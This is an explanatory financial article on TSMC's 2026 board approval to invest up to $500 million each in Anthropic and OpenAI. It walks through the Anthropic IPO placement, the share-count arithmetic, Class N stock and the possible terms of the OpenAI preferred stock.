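# TSMC's 2026 investments in OpenAI and Anthropic

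## TSMC, the two AI companies and the board decision of 10 November 2026

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest manufacturer of chips designed by other companies. On 10 November 2026 its board approved buying up to $500 million of stock in Anthropic and up to $500 million in OpenAI, two American companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models and sell access to them. Nine days later, TSMC announced the Anthropic purchase, for almost exactly $500 million. There is no public sign so far that it has bought stock in OpenAI.

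The choice of companies is more unusual than the sums. TSMC's earlier stakes went mostly to chip design firms that might one day place orders with it, according to Newtalk新聞's *台積電壓線入股Anthropic和OpenAI 同步成立投資子公司！拆解護國神山兩路策略 押寶下一個「類輝達」* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese magazine Business Today. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, use enormous numbers of chips made by TSMC, but most of the money they spend on computing passes through other companies before any of it reaches TSMC.

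### What a foundry does

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. Morris Chang founded TSMC in Hsinchu, Taiwan, in 1987 on the idea that a chip company could do only this. TSMC sells no processors under its own name, so it does not compete with the customers who give it their designs.

The customers are chip designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Apple, Qualcomm and many smaller firms. They design a chip's circuits and layout, pay a foundry to make it, and sell it as their own product. Nvidia is the best-known designer of AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models. Some of the largest buyers of computing, including Google and Amazon, now design accelerators for their own use, called custom chips. They often do this with a partner such as Broadcom.

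TSMC's part begins when the designer sends it a finished layout as a data file. The foundry turns the layout into a set of masks, plates that each hold the pattern for one layer of the chip. Machines project those patterns onto a silicon disc called a wafer. Between projections, the foundry etches material away, deposits new material and changes the silicon's electrical properties. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of these steps over several months. The finished wafer holds many copies of the same chip, ready for testing and cutting.

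An AI accelerator then needs a further stage called advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory chips into one unit. TSMC's main version for AI chips is CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). It puts the processor next to stacks of fast memory on a shared base with very dense wiring, because an accelerator waiting for data wastes much of its purchase price. The memory comes from other manufacturers, mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A shortage of packaging capacity delays accelerators just as a shortage of wafers would, so TSMC has to expand both.

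TSMC also has to build its factories before the orders arrive. An advanced factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build and equip, while demand for chips can change within a few quarters. TSMC is therefore always betting on chip demand several years ahead, whether or not it owns shares in the companies that use the chips.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic sell

OpenAI, founded in 2015, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, makes Claude. Both companies sell access to large AI models that run in data centres. Individuals and businesses pay subscriptions for chat and coding products. Software developers build their own products using the models and pay by the amount of text the models read and write.

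Every answer uses accelerator time, and training a new model can occupy many thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, so computing is one of the largest costs either company has. Neither owns a chip factory. They get most of their computing from cloud companies and other data-centre operators, whose accelerators mostly use chips made by TSMC. In its preliminary filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for a public share sale, Anthropic told investors that it relies on a few makers of processors and memory, mainly East Asian companies, for much of its computing, as Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* for Digitimes.

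Both companies are public benefit corporations (the "PBC" in their formal names). Their directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests, but the companies are still for-profit and can sell stock. OpenAI's stock is in OpenAI Group PBC, the business under the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation.

On 10 November neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's shares traded on a stock exchange, but Anthropic was about to hold an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. A private placement is a sale of shares to chosen buyers, without the registration that a public sale requires. Common stock gives its holder a proportional claim on whatever is left after the company has paid everyone with a prior claim, and usually a vote. Preferred stock carries contractual rights that common stock lacks, usually including earlier repayment if the company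 is sold or shuts down.

TSMC paid the IPO price for its Anthropic shares but bought them in a private placement, not in the IPO. According to Business Today's article in Newtalk新聞, Anthropic sold shares privately to seven technology companies at the same time as its IPO, and TSMC's amount was the smallest of the seven.

### What the board approved

黃 (2026), in *台積電重大宣布！Q3每股配息9元 再砸最多10億美元入股OpenAI、Anthropic*, gave a full account of the resolutions on the evening of the meeting. Four of them matter here:

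- up to $500 million for common stock of Anthropic, PBC, at whatever price Anthropic set for its IPO
- up to $500 million for preferred stock of OpenAI Group PBC
- up to $500 million to set up an investment company, which will take strategic stakes in the semiconductor industry and the businesses around it
- a capital budget of about $40.93 billion

The new investment company is separate from the two AI stakes, though most reports combined them. IO+'s *TSMC sets up $500 million fund to back the chip ecosystem* (2026) mentions backing young chip designers as one of the company's uses. Adding its $500 million ceiling to the ceilings for the two stakes gives $1.5 billion, which is why some accounts of the meeting give a total of $1 billion and others $1.5 billion.

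The capital budget, by contrast, is the board's advance approval of spending on TSMC's own factories and equipment. The November budget covers new and upgraded capacity for advanced chips, advanced packaging, and older and more specialised processes, along with factory construction and the systems that keep a factory supplied. 林 (2026), in *台積電董事會決議 Q3 配息調升至 9 元新高*, named CoWoS among the packaging technologies. For 2027, the budget also includes research and development, recurring capital spending, and leases that TSMC counts as assets. The budget is large enough to be mistaken for a forecast of what TSMC will spend in 2027, and 黃 warned readers not to read it that way.

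### Approved is not invested

The three investment resolutions allowed TSMC's management to spend up to $500 million on each item, but did not require or complete any investment. 黃 made this point on the day, and added that the amounts actually invested, the size of the stakes and the completion dates would have to wait for further disclosure.

Anthropic had not set an IPO price by that evening, so the number of shares $500 million would buy was unknown. The listing date was also uncertain. Newtalk reported in a headline the same day that Anthropic was pushing to list before Thanksgiving, at a valuation that might be as low as $1.1 trillion. If the offering had slipped into 2027, TSMC would have ended 2026 with approval to buy shares but no price set for them.

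The OpenAI resolution was even vaguer, specifying a type of stock and a maximum but no link to an IPO. 黃 cautioned against treating both purchases as part of a public offering.

Several headlines obscured the difference between approving an investment and making one. Design & Reuse's *TSMC Invests $1 Billion in OpenAI, Anthropic* presented two ceilings as one completed investment. 林's headline also had TSMC putting in $1 billion, although the article correctly gave that sum as a maximum. *Apple Chipmaker TSMC Approves Up to $1 Billion in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Levytam, 2026) and *TSMC plans investments in Anthropic, OpenAI* (Chen, 2026) were accurate because they included "up to" and "plans". As of 10 November, TSMC had not announced investing any money under these resolutions, and for OpenAI that has not visibly changed, although companies do usually spend what their boards approve for a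 named purchase.

The sequence so far:

- 10 November 2026: TSMC's board approves both purchases, each with a $500 million ceiling.
- 13 November: Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president of TSMC, tells foreign reporters in Japan that investing in the two companies strengthens the AI ecosystem in which TSMC takes part.
- 19 November: Anthropic's shares start trading on the Nasdaq exchange. TSMC announces that a subsidiary, TSMC Partners, has bought Anthropic stock for $499,999,968.
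- Early December: TSMC's OpenAI purchase still has the status it had on 10 November, approved and with no public report of completion.

*台积电子公司斥资5亿美元认购Anthropic股票*, a Chinese news brief by 钛媒体 on TSMC's announcement, gives the exact sum on 19 November. The sum is $32 below the board's ceiling, which is less than the $83 price of one more share, so TSMC bought as many shares as the board allowed. The stock is Class N, a kind of common stock that generally has no voting rights.

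webindia123's *TSMC invests USD 500 million in Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by the Taiwanese outlet Focus Taiwan, put the resulting stake at 0.03% of Anthropic. The same article treated the OpenAI half only as an authorisation. How much to read into the lack of news since then is hard to judge. TSMC disclosed the Anthropic purchase in a filing on the very day that the shares began trading, so a completed OpenAI purchase of similar size would probably have produced a similar filing. On the other hand, OpenAI's preferred stock has no listing date to force the timing, and a gap of a few weeks between approval and completion would be quite ordinary for a private deal.

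### How large the sums are for TSMC

If TSMC invests the maximum in both OpenAI and Anthropic, it will spend $1 billion in total, about 2.4% of the capital budget that the board approved at the same meeting.

The November budget was one of four that the board approved in 2026. *Taiwan’s TSMC greenlights $29.4bn expansion budget*, from IntelliNews, reported the August approval of $29.4 billion. The four budgets total about $146.6 billion, and $1 billion equals about 0.7% of that total.

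Here too, approval is different from spending. In July TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 capital spending to between $60 billion and $64 billion, from a range of $52 billion to $56 billion in April. The board therefore authorised more than twice as much during the year as TSMC expected to spend in it. Factories take years to build, so the money from one approval is spent over a long period, and some of November's budget is explicitly for 2027. Any comparison between the AI stakes and TSMC's spending on factories therefore depends on which figure is used. Against the 2026 spending forecast, $1 billion is about 1.6%.

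An analyst estimates that TSMC will earn close to $90 billion in 2026, which would make the two stakes roughly 1% of its net profit for the year. This estimate can be checked against TSMC's published results, given below in billions of New Taiwan dollars (NT$). The figures come from TSMC's releases of 12 May 2026 (first quarter), 11 August 2026 (second quarter) and 10 February 2026 (all of 2025), and from 黃 (third quarter of 2026).

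| Period | Revenue | Net profit |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,134.10 | 572.48 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1,270.38 | 706.56 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 1,494.24 | 763.06 |
| First nine months of 2026 | 3,898.72 | 2,042.10 |
| All of 2025 | 3,809.05 | 1,717.88 |

In the first nine months of 2026, TSMC took in more revenue, and made about 19% more profit, than in all of 2025. The third quarter was especially strong. In its release of 11 November 2025, TSMC had reported revenue of NT$989.92 billion and net income of NT$452.30 billion for the same quarter a year earlier, so revenue had grown by 51% and profit by 69%. Net profit was about half of revenue.

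IntelliNews valued TSMC's NT$7 dividend at $0.21 in August, or about NT$33 to the dollar. At that rate, the nine-month profit is about $62 billion, and the year's profit would be about $85 billion if the fourth quarter matches the third. The fourth quarter may well be better, since October's revenue was NT$586.8 billion, a monthly record according to Newtalk and about 18% above the third quarter's monthly average. Three months at October's pace, with the third quarter's profit margin, would bring the year's profit to about $89 billion. The analyst's figure therefore looks reasonable, though it depends a little on the last quarter going well. On any of these assumptions, $1 billion is between 1.1% and 1.2% of the year's profit.

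TSMC earned about NT$8.3 billion a day in the third quarter. At that rate, four days of earnings would pay for both stakes, and two days would pay for the Anthropic shares it has actually bought.

At the same meeting, the directors raised the quarterly cash dividend from NT$7 to NT$9 a share. 黃 gave earnings of NT$29.43 a share for the quarter, which implies about 25.9 billion shares, so the extra NT$2 costs TSMC about NT$52 billion, or nearly $1.6 billion, a quarter. That is more than the combined ceilings for Anthropic, OpenAI and the new investment company.

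## How TSMC bought Anthropic shares at the IPO price

On 10 November TSMC's board set a maximum amount to invest in Anthropic, at whatever share price the IPO set. Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share eight days later, so TSMC got 6,024,096 shares for $500 million, about 0.045% of the company. The sale was completed on 20 November. The shares closed at about $121 on 3 December, giving TSMC a gain of roughly $229 million, though it cannot easily turn that gain into cash before May 2027.

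### From a sum of money to a number of shares

On the day of TSMC's board meeting, Anthropic began its roadshow, the period in which a company and its banks present a share offering to large investors and collect orders. The planned offering was 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reported that an updated filing that day named seven companies that would buy a further $26 billion of stock in a private placement alongside the IPO.

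Each of the seven buyers committed to spend a set dollar amount because the share price was not yet known. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the final prospectus, which contains the definitive terms of the offering, describes the commitments as made "severally and not jointly". This means each buyer was responsible only for its own commitment, so TSMC would not have owed more if Nvidia had failed to pay its $10 billion.

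The banks then took orders for about a week. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still gave a price range of $70 to $78 and an offering of 825 million shares. The next evening, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83, about 6% above the top of the range, and an offering of 980 million shares. Companies rarely raise both the price and the size of an offering unless investors have ordered far more shares than were available.

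With the price known, each buyer's share count was its dollars divided by $83, rounded down to a whole share. For TSMC, the midpoint of the range and the final price compare as follows:

- at $74: $500,000,000 ÷ $74 = 6,756,756 shares
- at $83: $500,000,000 ÷ $83 = 6,024,096 shares

Strong demand for the IPO left TSMC with 732,660 fewer shares than it would have received at the midpoint price. At the 3 December price, those shares would be worth almost $89 million.

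Amazon took no part in the placement, but it held Anthropic notes (loans that convert into stock) with a principal of $6.2 billion and a fixed entitlement to about 1.84 billion shares. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the price increase from $74 to $83 added about $16.6 billion to the value of that entitlement. The seven placement buyers had committed fixed dollar amounts, so the same increase cut their combined total by about 38 million shares. TSMC and the other six began to gain from a higher share price only after the IPO had set the price they paid.

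### The conditions, and which sale depended on which

The placement could go ahead only if the IPO did. Cape Fear Advisors reports that the placement was to close immediately after the IPO, subject to conditions that included approval by Anthropic's stockholders. Anthropic already had that approval by the time it filed the final prospectus.

The private placement depended on the IPO, so TSMC would have kept its $500 million and received no shares if the IPO had collapsed. According to the prospectus, the IPO was "not contingent on the completion of the concurrent private placement". Public investors would therefore still have received their shares if the placement had collapsed, but Anthropic would have raised $26 billion less than it hoped.

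Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the IPO closed the next day. This gap is normal, because trading starts once the price is set, and the money and shares change hands shortly afterwards. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that both the IPO and the placement had closed. TSMC made its announcement on 19 November, when the price and share count were certain but the sale was not yet complete.

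*Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) listed TSMC among the offering's cornerstone investors. Cornerstone investors usually agree in advance to buy shares in the IPO itself, but TSMC bought only through the placement.

This route gave TSMC its full $500 million worth of shares at $83. In an IPO, the banks decide how many shares each investor receives, and most get less than they asked for when orders exceed supply. Anyone who bought when trading opened paid $111.50. In return for this access, TSMC had to commit before it knew the price, and it received shares that have no general vote and are hard to sell for the first six months.

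### The seven buyers

The percentages below use the roughly 13.37 billion shares that Anthropic had outstanding after both sales.

| Buyer | Amount | Class N shares bought | Portion of Anthropic bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | 120,481,927 | 0.90% |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | 120,481,927 | 0.90% |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | 30,120,481 | 0.23% |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | 12,048,192 | 0.09% |
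| Micron | $1.0 billion | 12,048,192 | 0.09% |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | 12,048,192 | 0.09% |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | 6,024,096 | 0.045% |
| Total | $26.0 billion | 313,253,007 | 2.34% |

The individual counts come from Cape Fear Advisors and add up exactly to the total in Anthropic's closing statement. TSMC supplied just under 2% of the money. Google's figure in the table covers only its new purchase. Google already owned a large block of Anthropic stock and held 13.4% of the company after the sale, before counting the extra IPO shares that the banks had an option to buy.

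Almost half of the $26.0 billion replaced funding that Anthropic had already arranged with Google and AMD. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Google's $10 billion came out of the $20 billion in further financing that Anthropic could request from it, leaving $10 billion. AMD had earlier agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock in stages, as its chip deliveries reached certain milestones, and its $2.5 billion counts against that commitment dollar for dollar. Anthropic therefore received $12.5 billion sooner and with fewer conditions, but gave up the same amount of later funding.

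Nvidia's $10 billion may also have come from an earlier commitment. In 2025 Nvidia disclosed an agreement to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors linked that agreement to the placement, but said this was its own inference. Neither Cape Fear Advisors nor Zinner traces TSMC's $500 million to an earlier commitment. That and the board resolution of 10 November suggest that TSMC's purchase was new money, though a small part of the total.

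### How much Anthropic raised

Reports of the IPO's size differ by tens of billions of dollars, mostly because they count different parts of it. In *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, Stan (2026) gave roughly $81 billion and called it the largest IPO on record. That figure covers 980 million shares at $83. The banks also had an option to buy 15% more shares at the IPO price, a common arrangement for meeting extra demand and steadying the price in early trading. They bought all 147 million of these shares, which brought the IPO to $93.5 billion.

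About $2 billion of the $93.5 billion went to selling shareholders, and Anthropic received the other $91.6 billion. The IPO and the placement together came to $119.5 billion. Zinner puts Anthropic's net proceeds at about $117 billion after the sellers' portion, the banks' fees and other expenses. TSMC's contribution is about 0.4% of that.

In an IPO, the banks buy the shares from the company slightly below the public price and keep the difference, called the underwriting discount. In Anthropic's IPO, the discount was $0.56122 a share, or about 0.7% of the price. Anthropic paid no discount on the placement. TSMC paid the same $83 a share as the public, so Anthropic kept the saving, which was about $3.4 million on TSMC's shares and $176 million on the whole placement.

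### What fraction of Anthropic TSMC owns

A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, and there is more than one reasonable way to count the shares. On 10 November, the day Anthropic published its price range, headlines gave valuations from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) attributes the spread to different share counts.

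At the final price, the main counts give these results:

| Which shares count | Number | Valuation at $83 | TSMC's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding, without those Anthropic holds through its own fund | 12.52 billion | $1.04 trillion | 0.048% |
| All outstanding | 13.37 billion | $1.11 trillion | 0.045% |
| Fully diluted | 18.14 billion | $1.51 trillion | 0.033% |

Outstanding shares are those that exist now. Anthropic placed about 847 million of them in its Public Benefit Fund. A wholly owned subsidiary holds those shares, so accounting rules exclude them even though they legally exist, which is why the first two rows differ.

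A fully diluted count adds shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Many of these are for employees, who hold options to buy stock at a set price and stock units that turn into shares if the employees stay long enough. The count also includes shares set aside for charitable donations and past acquisitions, and the shares that Amazon's remaining notes can convert into.

Options need an adjustment because their holders pay for the shares. The usual approach, the treasury stock method, assumes the company uses this money to buy back its own stock at the current price. Suppose an employee has an option on 100 shares at $8.30 each. Exercising it would bring Anthropic $830, enough to buy back 10 shares at $83, so the share count would rise by 90.

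Amazon's convertible notes are the largest single item that Cape Fear Advisors identifies in the gap between the outstanding and diluted share counts. A cap on Amazon's ownership limits how many notes it can convert at once, and the unconverted notes represent about 1.55 billion shares, nearly a third of the gap. The notes convert at about $3.37 a share and the stock trades above $100, so Amazon has a strong incentive to convert as soon as the cap allows, and most of these shares will probably be issued eventually.

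The headline valuation of about $1.5 trillion in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) matches the diluted share count. So does the 0.03% stake that Focus Taiwan reported for TSMC, since 6,024,096 divided by 18.14 billion is 0.033%. The better figure for TSMC's current stake is 0.045%. The diluted count gives a better estimate of its future stake if TSMC buys no more shares, because each newly issued share slightly reduces its percentage.

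Mixing outstanding and diluted share counts can badly distort a comparison over time. On 3 December, 东方财富网's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) gave Anthropic a market value of $1.57 trillion at a share price of $118.855. The share price had risen 43% since the IPO, but this market value was only about 5% above the $1.5 trillion in the IPO headlines. Dividing $1.57 trillion by $118.855 gives about 13.2 billion shares, so the December figure uses outstanding shares, while the IPO headlines used the diluted count.

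The dollar value of TSMC's investment in Anthropic depends only on the share price and the number of shares TSMC holds, which is 6,024,096.

### Class N stock and when TSMC can sell it

The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The seven placement buyers received Class N, which has the same claim on Anthropic's profits and assets but no vote except where the law requires one. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic has five classes of common stock and that Class N holders are mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google. TSMC gave up little by going without a vote, because a company of Anthropic's founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote.

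According to Anthropic's November filing, Class N shares generally convert to Class A when their holder sells or transfers them to an unaffiliated party. A buyer of TSMC's shares would therefore receive ordinary voting stock that trades on Nasdaq, and TSMC's lack of a vote would give the buyer no reason to pay less. A transfer from TSMC Partners to its parent would presumably not convert the shares, since the two are affiliated.

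TSMC cannot yet freely sell the Anthropic shares it bought in the placement on the exchange. They are unregistered and so count as restricted securities, which US law lets holders resell only if the company registers them later or the sale fits an exemption. The most common exemption for public sales, Rule 144, generally lets a holder with no control over the company sell after six months if the company has been publishing regular reports. For TSMC, that would be around 20 May 2027. Until then, it could look for a private buyer, who would probably want a discount because the shares would still be restricted.

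Early investors and employees usually sign a lock-up, a promise to the banks not to sell for a set time after an IPO, often 180 days. Cape Fear Advisors reports that TSMC's placement shares carry no lock-up with the banks and no similar agreement with Anthropic. This may make little practical difference to when TSMC can sell, because 180 days is almost the same as the six-month limit on its shares. But lock-ups often prohibit private sales and hedging too, and no such contract stops TSMC from doing either.

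### What the stake has been worth

The value of TSMC's Anthropic shares has changed a lot in two weeks. Each row below multiplies a share price by TSMC's 6,024,096 shares. The figures ignore any discount for resale restrictions, so they slightly overstate the value of shares that TSMC cannot yet sell on Nasdaq.

| Date | Share price | Value of stake | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO price | $83.00 | $500.0 million | none |
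| 19 November, open | $111.50 | $671.7 million | +$171.7 million (34%) |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $585.4 million | +$85.4 million (17%) |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | $535.6 million | +$35.6 million (7%) |
| 23–27 November, low | $73.85 | $444.9 million | −$55.1 million (−11%) |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $641.3 million | +$141.3 million (28%) |
| 3 December, close | about $121.04 | $729 million | +$229 million (46%) |

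The shares jumped at the open on 19 November but lost half of that gain by the close. They ended the day at $97.17, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Shares Plunge Over 9% After Record IPO Debut* (2026). *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026) reported that they fell another 8.5% the next day as investors sold AI stocks generally. TSMC completed its purchase the day of that second fall.

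Investors had many reasons to disagree about Anthropic's value. The company took in $16.2 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, against $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to Stan. But it lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge. Free Press Journal mentioned worries about a valuation of roughly 40 times annual sales. At that multiple, a modest change in what investors expect Anthropic to earn several years from now can move the share price a great deal.

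In the week after the IPO closed, TSMC was losing money on the investment. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), an automated summary of other outlets' reports, gives a low of $73.85 for that week. It then reports two consecutive double-digit daily rises, which took the shares to $106.45 on 30 November. The shares kept climbing, and *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report, calls the close on Thursday 3 December a record.

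Two price reports from the next morning imply that the record was a close of about $121.04. 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨，盘中创上市新高，将于12月21日纳入纳指100* had the shares at $121.74, up 0.58% on the day. Minutes later, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) had them at $114.44, down 5.45%. The fall between the two reports cut the value of TSMC's stake by about $44 million.

The shares may have closed even higher on 4 December. *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (商业侦探社, 2026) reported that they rose 4.1% to another record while Nvidia fell by more than 7%. That would mean a closing price of about $126 and a gain for TSMC of about $259 million. The article is labelled as AI-generated and gives no closing price in dollars, so the figure for 3 December is safer to use.

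Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on Nasdaq, on 21 December, which may explain part of the recent rise in its share price. Funds that track the index will have to buy the stock, and other investors often buy ahead of them. That demand has little to do with Anthropic's business and could fade well before TSMC can sell on the exchange.

The gains and losses are small for TSMC. Its gain as of 3 December was slightly less than its average daily profit in the third quarter, and its loss at the November low was worth about five hours of profit at that rate.

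## How the OpenAI preferred stock purchase works

TSMC's board approved the purchase of up to $500 million of OpenAI preferred stock but set no price, date or funding round. OpenAI was raising money privately that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and TSMC most likely planned to buy in that round. If so, $500 million would buy about 0.04% of the company. Preferred stock might protect TSMC if someone bought OpenAI at a low price, but this protection usually ends when a company goes public, which OpenAI plans to do in 2027.

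### The autumn funding round

OpenAI opened talks with investors in September, after postponing its IPO. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that investors were initially offering a $1.2 trillion valuation, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. By late October, the plan was a $30 billion "bridge" to fund the company until its IPO, according to *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round* (Wheatley, 2026).

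OpenAI received the first $11 billion on 6 November, at the $1.25 trillion valuation. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (Reuters, 2026) cites two investors as saying that SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, took part. *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (杨, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that also named the fund managers Coatue and T. Rowe Price. OpenAI expected the rest within weeks, for a total of up to $20 billion, and was working with banks to raise money from wealthy individuals and small investors.

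Reuters reported that OpenAI first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion, while Bloomberg and Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, put the figure at $1.4 trillion. The Financial Times reported "at least" $1.4 trillion, which fits either figure. The reports may differ because OpenAI lowered its request during the talks. The final valuation was much closer to the investors' September offer than to OpenAI's own figure, but it was still 47% above the $852 billion valuation from March, when OpenAI raised $122 billion.

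The amount raised since then is also unclear. On 12 November, *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) repeated the $15 billion figure from a social media post that cited CNBC. But on 1 December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). Perhaps the $15 billion included promises from investors who had not yet paid. The $11 billion figure is safer to use because it is more recent and comes from more detailed reporting.

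OpenAI has had trouble finding the remaining money and has given investors more time to commit. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that investors complained about unclear finances and heavy spending. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter. In September it told investors to expect annualised revenue of $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month before. The round was still open on 6 December, according to *El Financial Times enfría la ronda de financiación de OpenAI* (Qué!, 2026).

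### Whether TSMC is part of the round

Neither company has publicly linked TSMC's purchase to this round, and TSMC is not among the investors that Reuters and Bloomberg named. The evidence for a link is indirect but fairly strong. TSMC's board met four days after the first $11 billion arrived, when OpenAI still had up to $9 billion of stock to sell. The board approved a purchase of preferred stock, which private companies usually sell in such rounds. OpenAI would also have found it awkward to explain to its other new investors why TSMC was paying a different price in the same month.

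TSMC could still have negotiated a separate deal, as suppliers sometimes do. AMD, for example, agreed to buy Anthropic stock in stages tied to chip deliveries. But no such agreement between TSMC and OpenAI is public.

If TSMC is in the round, its investment is almost certainly in a later part, because investors had paid the first $11 billion before TSMC's board approved the purchase. The full $500 million would be 2.5% of a $20 billion round. TSMC would also benefit from the lower valuation, because the same money would have bought about 0.036% of OpenAI at $1.4 trillion, or 0.033% at $1.5 trillion.

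Taiwanese rules generally require listed companies to announce large purchases of securities within two days, and signing a contract can start that period. TSMC has announced no purchase from OpenAI, so it had probably not signed a binding agreement or paid by early December. OpenAI is short of buyers and has little reason to turn TSMC away, so the delay is probably due more to the slow funding round than to a refusal by OpenAI.

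### What preferred stock pays if the company is sold

Preferred stock normally gives its holder a choice when someone buys the company. The holder can take the liquidation preference, a fixed amount that the company must pay before common stockholders receive anything. Or the holder can convert the preferred shares into common stock and take a proportional share of the price. With the most usual terms, the payout is the larger of the two:

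payout = the larger of (liquidation preference) and (ownership share × sale price)

The example below assumes that TSMC invests the full $500 million at a $1.25 trillion valuation. OpenAI's actual preference terms are not public, so the example also assumes a standard "one-times, non-participating" preference. "One-times" means that the preference equals the amount TSMC paid, and "non-participating" means that TSMC must choose between the preference and a share of the sale price.

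Suppose a buyer later pays $600 billion for OpenAI, net of debt. Converting its preferred shares would give TSMC 0.04% of that, or $240 million. TSMC would keep the shares instead, because the preference would return its full $500 million even though OpenAI had lost more than half its value.

| Sale price after debts | Value if TSMC converts | Value of the preference | TSMC receives |
|---|---|---|---|
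| $100 billion | $40 million | $352 million | $352 million |
| $600 billion | $240 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| $1.25 trillion | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| $2 trillion | $800 million | $500 million | $800 million |

In the $100 billion case, the price would not cover every preference in full. The table assumes that investors in the March round and a completed $20 billion autumn round rank equally, with claims totaling $142 billion, so each would get about 70 cents on the dollar. If the March investors ranked ahead of TSMC, their $122 billion of claims would use up the whole price and TSMC would get nothing.

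The conversion column also assumes, for simplicity, that every other investor converts. At $600 billion, the March investors would do better to take their preferences too, which would leave less for common stockholders. TSMC would then get a little under $220 million by converting.

Different terms could change these results substantially. With a participating preference, TSMC would take its $500 million first and then share in what was left, receiving up to about $740 million in total at the $600 billion price. A two-times preference would pay it $1 billion. Investors can sometimes get terms like these when a company is struggling to raise money, but nothing public suggests that OpenAI has offered them.

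A liquidation preference gives much less protection if OpenAI fails outright, because the company would have to pay lenders and other creditors before any stockholders, preferred or common. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cited a July report by The Information that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centres. Most of that is future spending rather than debt, and suppliers could resell some of the capacity, but their claims for broken contracts could still use up OpenAI's remaining assets.

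The preference would help TSMC most if OpenAI lost much of its value but still found a buyer. That is possible, but very few companies could afford a $600 billion acquisition. An IPO is a much more likely way for an OpenAI investor to cash out.

### Which terms are public

According to 黃 and 林, the board resolution gives only the seller, the type of stock and the $500 million ceiling. The $1.25 trillion valuation comes from reports on the funding round and applies to TSMC's purchase only if TSMC buys in that round.

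The undisclosed terms include:

- the price per share and the number of shares
- the size of the liquidation preference, and whether it is participating
- where TSMC would rank among other preferred stockholders
- when the stock converts into common stock, and at what ratio
- any dividends, votes or rights to information
- any limits on selling the stock
- the closing date and any conditions

Some of this information may become available before OpenAI publishes an IPO prospectus. OpenAI Group PBC is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware companies generally set out the rights of their preferred stock in a certificate that they file with the state. The certificate would normally cover the preference, ranking and conversion terms, but it would not usually name TSMC or give the size of its purchase. Investors often put information rights and limits on sales in private contracts.

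### What happens at an IPO

Preferred stock in a private company usually converts into common stock automatically when the company goes public, as long as the IPO meets a minimum size or price. Conversion ends the liquidation preference, which is the earlier investors' right to be paid first in a sale, so the company can offer the public a simpler set of shares.

If OpenAI listed at a valuation of $1 trillion, TSMC's 0.04% stake would be worth $400 million after conversion, $100 million less than it paid. If the whole company were sold at that price instead, TSMC would get back the full $500 million through its liquidation preference.

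Some investors protect themselves against this with an IPO ratchet, a clause that gives them extra shares if the IPO price is too low. When the payments company Square went public at $9 a share in 2015, a ratchet gave more stock to the investors who had paid about $15.46 a share in its last private round. In the $1 trillion example, TSMC would need 25% more shares to get back to $500 million, which would slightly reduce the percentages owned by OpenAI's other stockholders.

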